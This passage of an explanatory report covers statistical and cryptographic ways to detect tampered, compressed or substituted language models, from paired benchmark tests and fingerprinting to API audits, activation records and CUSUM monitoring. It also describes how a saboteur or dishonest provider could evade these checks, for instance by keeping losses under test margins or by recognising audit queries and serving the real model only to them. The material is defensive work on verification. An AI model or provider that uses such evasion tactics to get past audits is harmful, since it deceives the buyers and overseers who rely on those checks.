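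The manufacturer should compare a downloaded 4-bit file with a 4-bit file it made itself from the signed weights, in the same format. An untampered 4-bit copy of Llama 8B would fail a test against the full-precision original because quantization itself lowers the score. If the tester allowed a two-point loss to account for this, a saboteur could go unnoticed as long as the tampering and quantization together lowered the score by no more than two points.

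A failed test doesn't show who or what caused the loss. The 4-bit version of Llama 70B scored 17.7% instead of 57.2%. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the serving software, because the same file did much better when run in a different program.

### Combining benchmarks and checking by task

A tester with several benchmarks needs a single decision. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to reach one:

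- The pooled test adds up b and c across all benchmarks. In their simulations it was the most powerful when every task got slightly worse.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most striking loss, then uses simulation to work out how often the worst of several benchmarks would look that bad by chance. It did best when only one task was affected.
- Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, came between the other two in both situations.

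They flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%. This rule could flag up to 15% of harmless models, although the rate in their simulations was lower. To guarantee a rate of no more than 5%, a tester can set the threshold for each test at about 1.7%.

The invented Portuguese example, in which the altered copy got ten fewer of the 20 Portuguese questions right, shows why one pooled test isn't enough. Suppose those ten losses came with no gains, and the other 980 questions produced 24 losses and 24 gains. The pooled test compares 34 losses with 24 gains, a difference that chance would produce about 12% of the time. A test of Portuguese alone compares ten losses with no gains, which chance would produce about once in 1,000 tries. Even after allowing for the fact that five languages were tested, the tester should raise the alarm.

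In the real experiments, an 8-bit version of Llama 8B lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it got 17 questions wrong that the original model got right, and four right that the original got wrong. The max-drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.013, so the rule flags this version, although the paper's discussion doesn't mention it. This could be a real loss confined to science or one of the false alarms the rule allows, and testing both models on new science questions would show which it is.

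To detect a five-point loss in Portuguese with 10% disagreement, the manufacturer would need about 250 Portuguese reports. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 test questions per language. It calculates that, at a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the questions would have to differ by 34 points in a language for the test to separate them reliably. It therefore doesn't rank systems by language.

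Counting repeated runs of the same questions as separate data can overstate the evidence for a loss. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions gives b = 30 and c = 25, for a z of 0.67, which is no evidence of a loss. If the answers never vary, counting 20 runs gives b = 600 and c = 500, and z rises to 3.0 even though the repeats add no information. Kübler and colleagues avoid this by first averaging the runs for each question. They then choose at random, for each question, whether to swap the two models' scores. They repeat this many thousands of times and count how often the shuffled results show a loss as large as the real one.

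This method also handles partial marks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave a p-value of 0.0014 for an 8-bit model. Reducing each score to a pass or a fail raised the p-value to 0.047, because a narrow loss then counted the same as a complete one.

Repeated runs help when answers vary between runs, as they do with agents. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes nine complete runs of each agent for 80% power, and 15 for 95%.

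### Leaving out questions that never change

Questions on which the models agree take compute without adding information. Kübler and colleagues therefore shortened MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. They ran the original Llama 8B ten times with some randomness in its choice of words, then removed the 5,604 questions it got right every time or wrong every time.

Removing these questions cut the benchmark by almost half. (The paper says 6,807 questions remain, but subtracting the number removed leaves 6,428.) The shorter version takes less compute to run but is slightly less sensitive, keeping 86% of the disagreements for the 4-bit model and 89% for the 8-bit KV cache.

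A shortened test suits routine checks for bugs and careless compression. It is riskier for detecting sabotage, because the removed questions include those that the original model always gets right. Suppose the original model always sorted reports about one type of pump correctly, and an attacker made the factory's model misread all of them. The shortened test might contain none of those reports. The manufacturer should keep the full set for deciding whether to accept a new model.

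### Inputs chosen to react to any change

Finding out whether a model has changed takes far fewer questions than measuring how much accuracy it has lost. If two copies run on the same hardware with software that gives repeatable answers, a single different answer proves that something has changed. The number of questions needed is:

questions = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − share of answers that change)

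If 5% of answers change, 90 random questions give a 99% chance of seeing at least one changed answer. Measuring a one-point loss with the same share of changed answers takes about 3,100 questions.

Choosing inputs carefully can further reduce the number needed. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) introduced an early method, sensitive-sample fingerprinting. If a model multiplies its input by a weight, raising the weight by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1 times the input. The output therefore changes ten times as much for an input of 10 as for an input of 1, and does not change for an input of zero. The method starts with ordinary images and adjusts their pixels slightly to make the outputs as sensitive as possible to the weights. Some units in a network stay inactive for a given image, which hides changes to their weights, so the method uses a set of images that together activate as many units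 as possible.

He and colleagues report detecting more than 99% of changes with fewer than ten images, even when the service returned only its top answer. They tested backdoors, targeted errors, compression and arbitrary changes, mostly in small image networks. They left out attacks that make a model worse at everything because, they argue, ordinary inputs would "trivially" expose them. That is true of a large loss but not of a one-point loss, as the table of sample sizes shows.

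Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, looked for inputs close to the boundary between two answers, where a slight change in the model can tip the result. They compared several kinds of these "markers" with ordinary test images:

- images of random black and white dots, unlike anything in the training data;
- test images whose label changed when the researchers added small random amounts to every weight;
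- test images altered just enough to push them across a boundary.

In one experiment, a backdoor lowered a digit-recognition model's accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%, a loss that would take thousands of ordinary test images to measure. The backdoor changed the model's labels for 5.2% of ordinary test images and 45.6% of the random-dot images. By the formula above, detecting a change with 99% confidence would take 86 ordinary images or eight random-dot ones. Results on five larger image networks were similar, with labels for markers up to 15 times as likely to change as those for ordinary images.

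The method can miss very small changes. In another network, setting the smallest weights to zero lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, and none of the 100 markers changed. A slightly gentler setting still altered the weights but left accuracy on the 10,000 test images unchanged. A hash would have revealed both changes immediately.

Le Merrer and Trédan could rule out false alarms because they assumed that an unchanged model always gives the same answer. Language models often don't, especially when the top answers are nearly tied, so later methods compare patterns of answers. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier method for language models. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, looks for prompts whose output is very sensitive to changed weights but which almost always get the same first token from the original model. It reports detecting up to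 98.8% of cases of very light fine-tuning with five such prompts. Its test also distinguishes a changed model from one that merely runs at a different temperature.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, take the opposite approach and look for prompts on which the original model is about equally likely to produce either of two first tokens. Even a small change to the weights usually makes one of them clearly more likely. Across nine language models and many kinds of change, the method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For a model with just one step of fine-tuning, the figure was 87%. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as the closest competing method that also used only the model's text.

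None of these methods measures harm. Le Merrer and Trédan counted 8-bit quantization as an attack even when it raised a network's accuracy from 98.49% to 98.51%. Sensitive inputs are therefore unsuitable for accepting a converted or fine-tuned model, whose weights are supposed to differ from the original's. They are useful for checking a device that should be running one exact file but whose storage the tester can't read. If an answer changes, the tester can run the paired test to measure any loss of accuracy.

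### Questions an attacker could anticipate

Sensitive inputs work only if the attacker doesn't know which ones the tester will use. They also tend to look unusual, and *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) found that a dishonest provider can often recognise them. Testing with ordinary questions that are kept secret may therefore take fewer queries overall.

A public benchmark has a similar weakness. An attacker who has the questions can check that the altered model still passes, and confine the damage to inputs that the benchmark doesn't cover. The fast16 malware similarly left car-crash simulations unaltered. A good score is still useful evidence that bugs or careless compression haven't degraded the model, because nobody has tailored their effects to the test.

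The safest test questions are those written after the attacker altered the model. The manufacturer can wait until the candidate copy arrives, record its hash, and then draw a random sample of newer fault reports. This is affordable because technicians have to label only the reports on which the copies disagree. An older secret test set is second best, and each run on a machine that outsiders control increases the risk that it leaks.

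The reference model's recorded answers, the labels and the scoring program need protection, as the questions do, because someone who can edit any of them can make b and c come out equal. These files belong on a computer that the people who supply and install the model can't write to, and the manufacturer can sign them in the same way as the model.

A random sample of secret questions will still contain few examples of a rare task. A sample of 6,200 would include about 31 reports on the type of pump targeted in the earlier example, and the attack would cause about 25 extra errors. The pooled test would usually miss them, but counting errors separately for that type of pump would make them obvious.

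The tester doesn't know in advance which pump to look at, and with hundreds of possible groupings, some will look bad by chance. One solution is to split the disagreements at random into two halves, search the first half freely for the worst-affected group, and then test only that group on the second half. The p-value from this test needs no correction for the number of groups searched, because the second half wasn't used to choose the group.

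### What a passed test rules out

A test that finds no significant loss sets an upper limit on the loss. With 95% confidence, the true loss is below:

measured loss + 1.645 × √(r ÷ N)

For 6,200 questions and 10% disagreement, the second term is 0.66 points. A copy that scores the same as the reference could still be up to 0.66 points worse, which at the factory would mean about 2,400 extra errors a year. A copy that scores 0.6 points worse also passes, and its true loss could be nearly 1.3 points.

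A short test does little to rule out a small loss. With 200 questions and the same disagreement rate, a copy that is one point worse passes almost 90% of the time. A supplier with something to hide would therefore prefer a short test, but an honest supplier might also choose one to save time.

The manufacturer can remove this incentive by accepting a copy only if the upper limit is below a margin fixed in advance, which makes a test with fewer questions harder to pass. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) applies a related rule to compressed models. It classes a model as equivalent if the whole range of plausible differences lies within three points either way, and as meaningfully worse if the whole range lies beyond a three-point loss. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) plans such tests from the disagreement rate, which determines the number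 of questions needed more directly than the benchmark's difficulty does.

With a one-point margin, 6,200 questions and 10% disagreement, the reversed rule works as follows:

| True loss of the copy | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 0.5 points | 34% |
| 1 point | 5% |

Rejecting a fifth of good copies may be unacceptable. Raising their chance of acceptance to 95% would take about 10,800 questions. Any finite test will sometimes miss losses smaller than the one it is designed to detect. As the middle row shows, an attacker who settles for a loss of half a point has about one chance in three of passing.

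If a supplier may resubmit a rejected copy and each attempt uses new questions, a copy that is exactly one point worse has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The manufacturer should identify each copy by its hash and combine the results of all its attempts, so that resubmitting the same file only makes the measurement more precise.

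## Checking a model that someone else runs

A company that uses a model over the internet sends questions and gets text back, so it can't hash the weights or read back the server's storage. If it has an approved copy of the same model, it can still run the paired accuracy test on the provider's answers, but detecting a one-point loss that way usually takes thousands of questions. The methods below instead check whether the answers come from the promised model. Some need only 100 or 200 answers, but detecting a different model doesn't show that its answers are worse.

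The buyer's options depend mainly on whether the weights are public. If the factory stops running its own language model and rents the same open model from a hosting company, it can run a trusted copy on a rented GPU for an afternoon and compare the answers. A customer who buys a closed model through a reseller can compare its answers only with those from the developer's own service. A customer who buys directly from the developer can compare the model's answers only with those it received earlier.

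### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample test, the standard statistical method for deciding whether two batches of data come from the same source. It works as follows:

1. The buyer chooses about 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each from the provider and ten from a trusted copy, using the same settings.
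2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the buyer counts the positions where both have the same token.
3. The buyer averages these counts for pairs of trusted answers, pairs of provider answers and mixed pairs, then calculates a distance.
4. The buyer shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the two models probably differ.

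distance = trusted average + provider average − 2 × mixed average

If two trusted answers match in 12 positions on average, two provider answers in 14, and a mixed pair in 9, the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. For two copies of the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero.

In simulations with five open models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text.) The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

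Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in summer 2024. Each endpoint was one company's service for one Llama model, and nine companies ran them. Eleven endpoints gave answers that didn't fit Meta's published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so chance would explain fewer than one of the eleven. Some endpoints' answers differed from those of Meta's weights as much as a completely different model's would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

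A failed test doesn't prove that a provider is cheating. In a later study, the same test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's hosted service every time, because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the detection rate fell to 21%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable host, and attributes them to differences in serving software.

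### Asking for a random number

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a cheaper way to identify a model from text alone. Language models are biased when asked to choose at random, and the bias differs between models. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

The full test has ten such tasks, including naming a colour, a city and the result of a coin flip, in each of four languages. For each of these 40 probes, the buyer uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often the provider and a trusted source give each answer. The divergence is 0 if the two sources give the same answers in the same proportions and 1 if they have no answers in common. If one source returns 42 in 80% of its answers and 37 in the rest, and the other does the reverse, the divergence is 0.28.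 The buyer averages the divergence over all the probes and rejects the provider's claim if the average is above a cut-off.

Bruckner measured 165 models for a total of $34.44. Two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, while answers from two different models were typically 0.46 apart. At the cut-off that made the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With only eight probes, or about 120 one-word answers, both rates rose to 10.6%.

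Real audits would make more mistakes than the experiment did, because when a claim about the model was true, the experiment compared two halves of data collected through the same mix of hosts. When the trusted answers came from a different host, the chance that a wrong model's answers differed more from them than the right model's did fell from 97% to 88%. Bruckner expects quantization to shift the answers too, but gives no detection rate for it. The test is a good first filter for whole-model swaps, but it makes too many mistakes to justify an accusation.

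Applied to the market, the test found large differences in 10 of 34 cases where two hosts served the same model. A difference counted as large if it exceeded the 5th percentile of the distances between different models, so a pair could meet this threshold and still be more alike than most pairs of different models. GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure, for example, were 0.39 apart. Bruckner therefore overstates the result in writing that these pairs differ more than two different models typically do. Bruckner also stresses that the differences can have innocent causes, including updated weights and openly permitted quantization.

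### Ranking each answer with a local copy

A buyer who can run the model locally can get more out of each answer, because the local copy shows how likely every token was. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use this as follows:

1. The buyer sends 100 ordinary prompts to the provider, once each, and generates 100 answers to each prompt with the local copy.
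2. The local copy ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. The buyer takes the logarithm of the rank of each token in an answer and averages these to get the answer's score. An answer made up only of first choices scores zero, and unusual wording scores higher.
3. For each prompt, the buyer finds what share of the local answers score below the provider's answer. If 73 of the 100 do, the percentile is 0.73.
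4. If both models are the same, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The buyer sorts them and measures how far they are from an even spread.

The measure in the last step is the Cramér–von Mises statistic, where n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest percentile:

ω² = 1 ÷ (12n) + the sum of ((2i − 1) ÷ (2n) − rᵢ)² over all n prompts

With 100 prompts, the formula compares the smallest percentile with 0.005, the next smallest with 0.015, and so on. If the provider's model often outputs words that have low probability under the local copy, too many percentiles fall near 1 and the statistic grows.

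Zhu and colleagues tested quantized substitutes, including cases where the provider sends them only some of the requests. The table gives the detection rate averaged over every share of requests sent to the substitute, from none to all. The false-alarm limit was 5%, so a test that raised alarms at random would score 0.05.

| Claimed model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, two-sample test | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, two-sample test |
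|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

None of the three methods worked reliably on the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, and the third did worst. The same was true with programming and mathematics prompts. Results for the 8-bit version of Llama were only slightly better.

This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, whose two-sample test did well against 8-bit models. The set-ups explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues gave that test 100 answers of up to 30 tokens, while Gao and colleagues used at least 250 answers of up to 50. Zhu and colleagues also averaged in cases where most requests still went to the real model. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also found that the two-sample test caught quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time,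 and usually about 5%. A buyer shouldn't rely on any of these tests to detect a switch to 8 bits.

How much this matters depends on what the provider compressed. Kübler and colleagues found that an 8-bit KV cache degraded Llama 8B far more than 8-bit weights did.

### Looking for a few odd answers

A provider can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If a substitute that is 15 points less accurate answers a tenth of the requests, average accuracy falls by 1.5 points, and most answers still come from the model the buyer paid for. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this case.

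The test uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has 4.6. The buyer runs each returned answer through the local copy and calculates:

z = (total surprisal − total the local copy would expect) ÷ standard deviation

If the expected total is 100, the standard deviation is 10 and the actual total is 135, then z is 3.5. The buyer counts the answers with z above 3.

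Honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, usually without saying so, which complicates the check. The buyer first finds the single temperature at which the z values of the whole batch add up to about zero, which removes any shift that all the answers share. The buyer then runs the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and sets the alarm threshold at the highest number of odd answers that an honest provider would normally produce. In one setting the threshold was seven, so eight odd answers out of 200 raised the alarm.

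Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest endpoints and found a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. The table shows how often the audit caught a substituted model, with short answers of up to 30 tokens and long ones of up to 400.

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
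| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | Previous release | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long answers | Previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long answers | Previous release, from the developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short answers | Smaller Gemma | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, long answers | Smaller Gemma | 95% | 100% | 100% |

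The first row is for the outside host. Across all 16 combinations tested, the median detection rate at 10% substitution was 99%. With thresholds set to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, the rank test and the two-sample test caught none of the main substitutes at that substitution rate. But the older model (third row) was almost undetectable when its answers came from the developer's own platform, and doubling the number of requests didn't help.

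The new test doesn't solve the 8-bit problem, because Mei and colleagues count 8-bit and even some 4-bit weights as legitimate. It is also poor at detecting tampered weights. If every answer comes from a copy that is slightly worse at everything, all the answers shift together, and the temperature adjustment would probably hide much of the shift.

### Recomputing answers under a shared seed

A buyer can detect far smaller changes if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) relies on the seed, a starting number that determines all the "random" numbers a language model uses to make its random choices. A buyer who knows the seed can repeat those choices.

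Suppose the factory's model scores "electrical" at 4.1 and "hydraulic" at 3.9. At a temperature of 1, common serving software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the seed gives 0.2 and 0.9, the totals are 4.3 and 4.8, so the answer is "hydraulic". Now suppose the provider has compressed the model and the score for "hydraulic" has dropped to 3.3. Its total is now 4.2, so the provider returns "electrical". The buyer recalculates with the trusted copy and the same seed, and finds that "electrical" should have lost by 0.5, which is the token's score. A harmless rounding difference of 0.01 would not have changed the answer.

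The buyer feeds the finished answer through the trusted copy in one pass, which is several times faster than generating the text again, and averages the gaps. When both sides are honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Even with a slightly wrong configuration, more than 95% often match, so the buyer needs many tokens to tell the difference. Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit weights within about 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, depending on the model and on how similar the two machines were.

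This is the main advance on the 8-bit problem since the study by Zhu and colleagues, but it comes from extra access and doesn't improve the earlier tests. Karvonen and colleagues also used Llama and Qwen models, so the result for Gemma and Mistral has not yet been directly retested. For one Qwen model, ordinary differences between two serving programs were about as large as the effect of an 8-bit cache, so a buyer has to decide whether to accept both.

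The provider has to let customers set the seed and has to say how it turns random numbers into tokens. At temperature zero, customers can run the check without any help. But a dishonest provider could then serve the real model only for requests at temperature zero.

### Activation records

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates on the way to an answer. They give much more information about the model than the final words do, because two models can choose the same word after quite different calculations. Storing them all would take about 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens of a Llama model with eight billion weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 258 bytes.

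Once every 32 tokens, the provider records only the 128 largest values in the last layer, because rounding affects large values least. It stores these values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial. The buyer runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether its largest values match the recorded ones within set limits.

Ong and colleagues report that the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision in their experiments, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues object that its fixed limits are too loose to catch quantization. The records seem good enough, though, because Karvonen and colleagues used them to detect an 8-bit cache after fitting the limits to each model. Their own version of the method, which compresses the activations with random numbers known to both sides, uses 25% to 75% less data. It needed two tokens to detect 4-bit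 weights and between four and 20 to detect an 8-bit cache.

An activation record shows that the right model processed the text, but another model could have written it. A provider could generate the answer with a worse model and then run the right model over it to produce a valid record. This would save no money, so a provider has no reason to do it to cut costs, but a saboteur might accept the expense. Also checking the sampled tokens under a shared seed closes most of this gap.

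The buyer can check a random sample of batches instead of all of them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model on computers that strangers contributed. The project used these records to decide which contributors to pay. Its checks ran up to 100 times faster than the original work, and contributors didn't know which batches it would check. If a buyer checks a random 5% of batches, a provider that cheats on 100 batches has a 99.4% chance of being caught.

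### Attestation and cryptographic proofs

Both of these can work for closed models, because the buyer doesn't need the weights. With hardware attestation, the buyer compares the hashes in the provider's signed report with those the developer published. This detects even a single-bit change in any file the report covers, but the buyer has to trust the chipmaker and, as the TEE.fail attack showed, whoever has physical access to the server.

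A cryptographic proof removes the need for that trust. The provider publishes a mathematical commitment to the weights, then proves that each answer was computed with those weights. These proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system called zkLLM that took 986 seconds for one stage and 803 for another, for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights. An answer of 2,000 tokens would therefore take about 23 days for the first stage and 19 for the second. A 2025 system still took 44 minutes per token for a smaller model.

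The table compares the methods. For tests that use a trusted copy, the buyer also has to be sure that the copy is the approved one.

| Method | What the buyer needs | Cost of one check | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Answers from a trusted copy | About 250 answers, under $1 | 8-bit weights in one study, missed in two others |
| Random-number fingerprint | Answers from a trusted source | 120 to 600 one-word answers, a few cents at most | A different model |
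| Rank test | A local copy | 100 answers, plus 10,000 generated locally | 4-bit weights, some of the time |
| API-TAIL | A local copy | 200 answers, under $0.16 and 2 to 8 GPU-minutes | A different model answering 5% to 10% of requests |
| Shared seed | A local copy and the provider's seed | 300 to 10,000 tokens | 8-bit KV cache |
| Activation records | A local copy and the provider's records | 2 to 20 tokens | 8-bit KV cache |
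| Attestation | Suitable hardware, and trust in its maker and the host | Under 7% of speed | One bit in a covered file |
| Cryptographic proof | A provider willing to produce proofs | Days per long answer in 2025 | Any departure from the committed calculation |

A shared seed is probably the best choice for the factory, which rents an open model, if the host supports it. The serving program vLLM already lets customers set a seed for each request. But the factory's answers are only one word long, so collecting 5,000 tokens would take at least five days. The factory could collect them faster by asking the model to add a short explanation to some answers.

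### Resellers of closed models

The worst results come from services that resell access to closed models such as GPT-5 without saying where they get it, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs and identifies 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers. Only one service had a valid company registration, and four have since shut down.

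They tested eight models on each of three of the services using LLMmap, a tool that sends chosen questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with six endpoints whose real models they knew, LLMmap flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. The two-sample test flagged honest endpoints 5% of the time and missed 19% of substitutions.

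Chance can't explain 11 failures out of 24, but some of the matches are odd. In four cases the match was a newer or larger model than the buyer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and a seller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that swap. At two services, GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion weights. But accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 points below that of the official GPT-5, and a model that small would almost certainly have done far worse. Either LLMmap picked the wrong model or the services sent only some requests to GLM-4-9B. The 46% failure rate is good evidence that something was wrong at many endpoints, but weaker evidence of which models they were running.

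In another case, which looks more like a typical substitution, the model that one service offered as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, against 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini. The gap on competition mathematics was 11 points, but a customer who checked only the science score could easily have missed the substitution.

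Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning cut short. A buyer therefore needs an accuracy test as well as an identity test. The researchers found no link between price and lost accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

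### Hosts of open models

Hosts of open models have done better, though not uniformly. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. Finding the outdated template was still useful, because it may make the model worse.

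Some model makers now test hosts themselves. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published K2 Vendor Verifier, which compares how hosts' copies of Kimi K2 call tools (request actions from other software). According to Karvonen and colleagues, some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity with the reference. These statistics are coarse, and 61% similarity doesn't mean that 39% of the answers were wrong. But checking tool calls is sensible because malformed ones can stop an agent from working.

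A model's maker has the best possible reference for checking hosts and a reputation to protect. But it may compete with those hosts if it also sells access to the model, so buyers should prefer tests that they can repeat. Making the test questions public helps hosts fix real faults, but it also lets a dishonest host learn to recognise the questions.

### Providers that recognise a test

A provider that recognises test questions can answer them with the real model and send everything else to a cheaper one. It might recognise a test by a published prompt, a question repeated ten times in a row or an account that belongs to a known auditor. Some providers may also imitate a model's fingerprint. Mei and colleagues note that other researchers have shown this to be possible.

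Bruckner argues that the random-number test resists this because a buyer can rephrase the questions endlessly, and a provider would more or less have to run the real model to imitate its answers to all of them. This is plausible, but Bruckner hasn't yet tested whether rephrasing changes the fingerprint. A factory that usually sends fault reports would also stand out to the provider if it suddenly asked for 120 random colours and cities.

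Tests are harder for a provider to recognise when they resemble ordinary traffic, so Zhu and colleagues designed the rank test to use real users' questions and send each prompt only once. They haven't tried it against a provider that knows exactly how the test works.

The safest approach is to check normal traffic instead of sending test questions. The API-TAIL test needs only a prompt and its answer, so a buyer can save its normal traffic and later choose 200 exchanges at random to check. When it answers, the provider cannot know which exchanges will be chosen. The shared-seed method works the same way if the buyer sends a seed with every request. To avoid detection, a provider would then have to serve the real model for nearly all of the traffic.

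## Monitoring a live model and finding the cause of a drop

A model can be altered after it passes its acceptance test, so its owner has to keep testing it. However, a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag an unchanged model about 18 times a year. After investigating that many false alarms, staff may well ignore a real one.

A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but makes small losses much harder to notice. Suppose the factory picks 500 of the day's reports at random as its canary set, the test questions it uses to watch the live model. It runs them through the live model and through the reference model on a trusted machine, and technicians label only the reports that the two models sent to different departments, about 60 a day. If exactly one model is right on 10% of the questions, the paired test described earlier gives:

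typical daily variation = √(0.10 ÷ 500) = 1.41 points

effect of a 1-point loss = 1 ÷ 1.41 = 0.71 standard deviations

To get only one false alarm a year, the factory has to set the alarm threshold 2.78 standard deviations below the average score, a level that random variation crosses on one day in 365. A 1-point loss lowers the average by 0.71 standard deviations, which leaves it 2.07 above the threshold. Random variation causes a drop at least that large on 1.9% of days, so the alarm takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.019, or about 52 days, to go off.

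### Adding up small deviations

The daily threshold wastes information because it forgets yesterday's result. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954, and factories have long used it to watch production processes. For the 500 daily questions, the rule is:

new total = old total + (questions only the reference got right − questions only the live model got right) − 2.5

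If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. The alarm sounds when the total passes 37.5.

A 1-point loss costs five questions a day, and the rule subtracts half of that. While the model is unchanged, the total therefore tends to fall by 2.5 a day and stays near zero. After a 1-point loss it tends to rise by 2.5 a day. In this invented example, the loss begins on day 4:

| Day | Only the reference right | Only the live model right | Difference | Running total |
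|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 27 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 23 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 22 | 26 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 31 | 21 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 27 | 24 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 29 | 22 | 7 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 25 | 26 | −1 | 9 |
| 8 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 18.5 |

The daily threshold would trigger an alarm only at a difference of 20 questions, and every day's difference is well below that. If the differences keep averaging five, the CUSUM will raise the alarm about eight days later.

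The numbers 2.5 and 37.5 come from a formula by the statistician David Siegmund, which Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give for both the unchanged and the shifted case. Here δ is the loss to detect, k is the amount subtracted each day and h is the alarm level, all in standard deviations. The best k is half of δ, or 0.354, and a stands for h + 1.166:

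days to a false alarm ≈ (e^(2ka) − 2ka − 1) ÷ 2k²

days to detect the loss ≈ (e^(−2(δ − k)a) + 2(δ − k)a − 1) ÷ 2(δ − k)²

An alarm level of h = 5.3 makes 2ka equal to 4.573, and 2k² is 0.25:

days to a false alarm ≈ (96.8 − 4.573 − 1) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 365

days to detect the loss ≈ (0.01 + 4.573 − 1) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 14

The standard deviation is about 7.07 questions out of 500, so k becomes 2.5 questions and h becomes 37.5. At the same false-alarm rate, the CUSUM detects a 1-point loss in about 14 days, compared with 52 for the daily threshold. At 1,000 reports a day, the model makes about 140 extra errors before the loss is detected, instead of 520.

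| True loss | Daily threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 130 days | 42 days |
| 1 point | 52 days | 14 days |
| 1.5 points | 23 days | 8 days |
| 2 points | 12 days | 6 days |
| 5 points | 1.3 days | 2 days |

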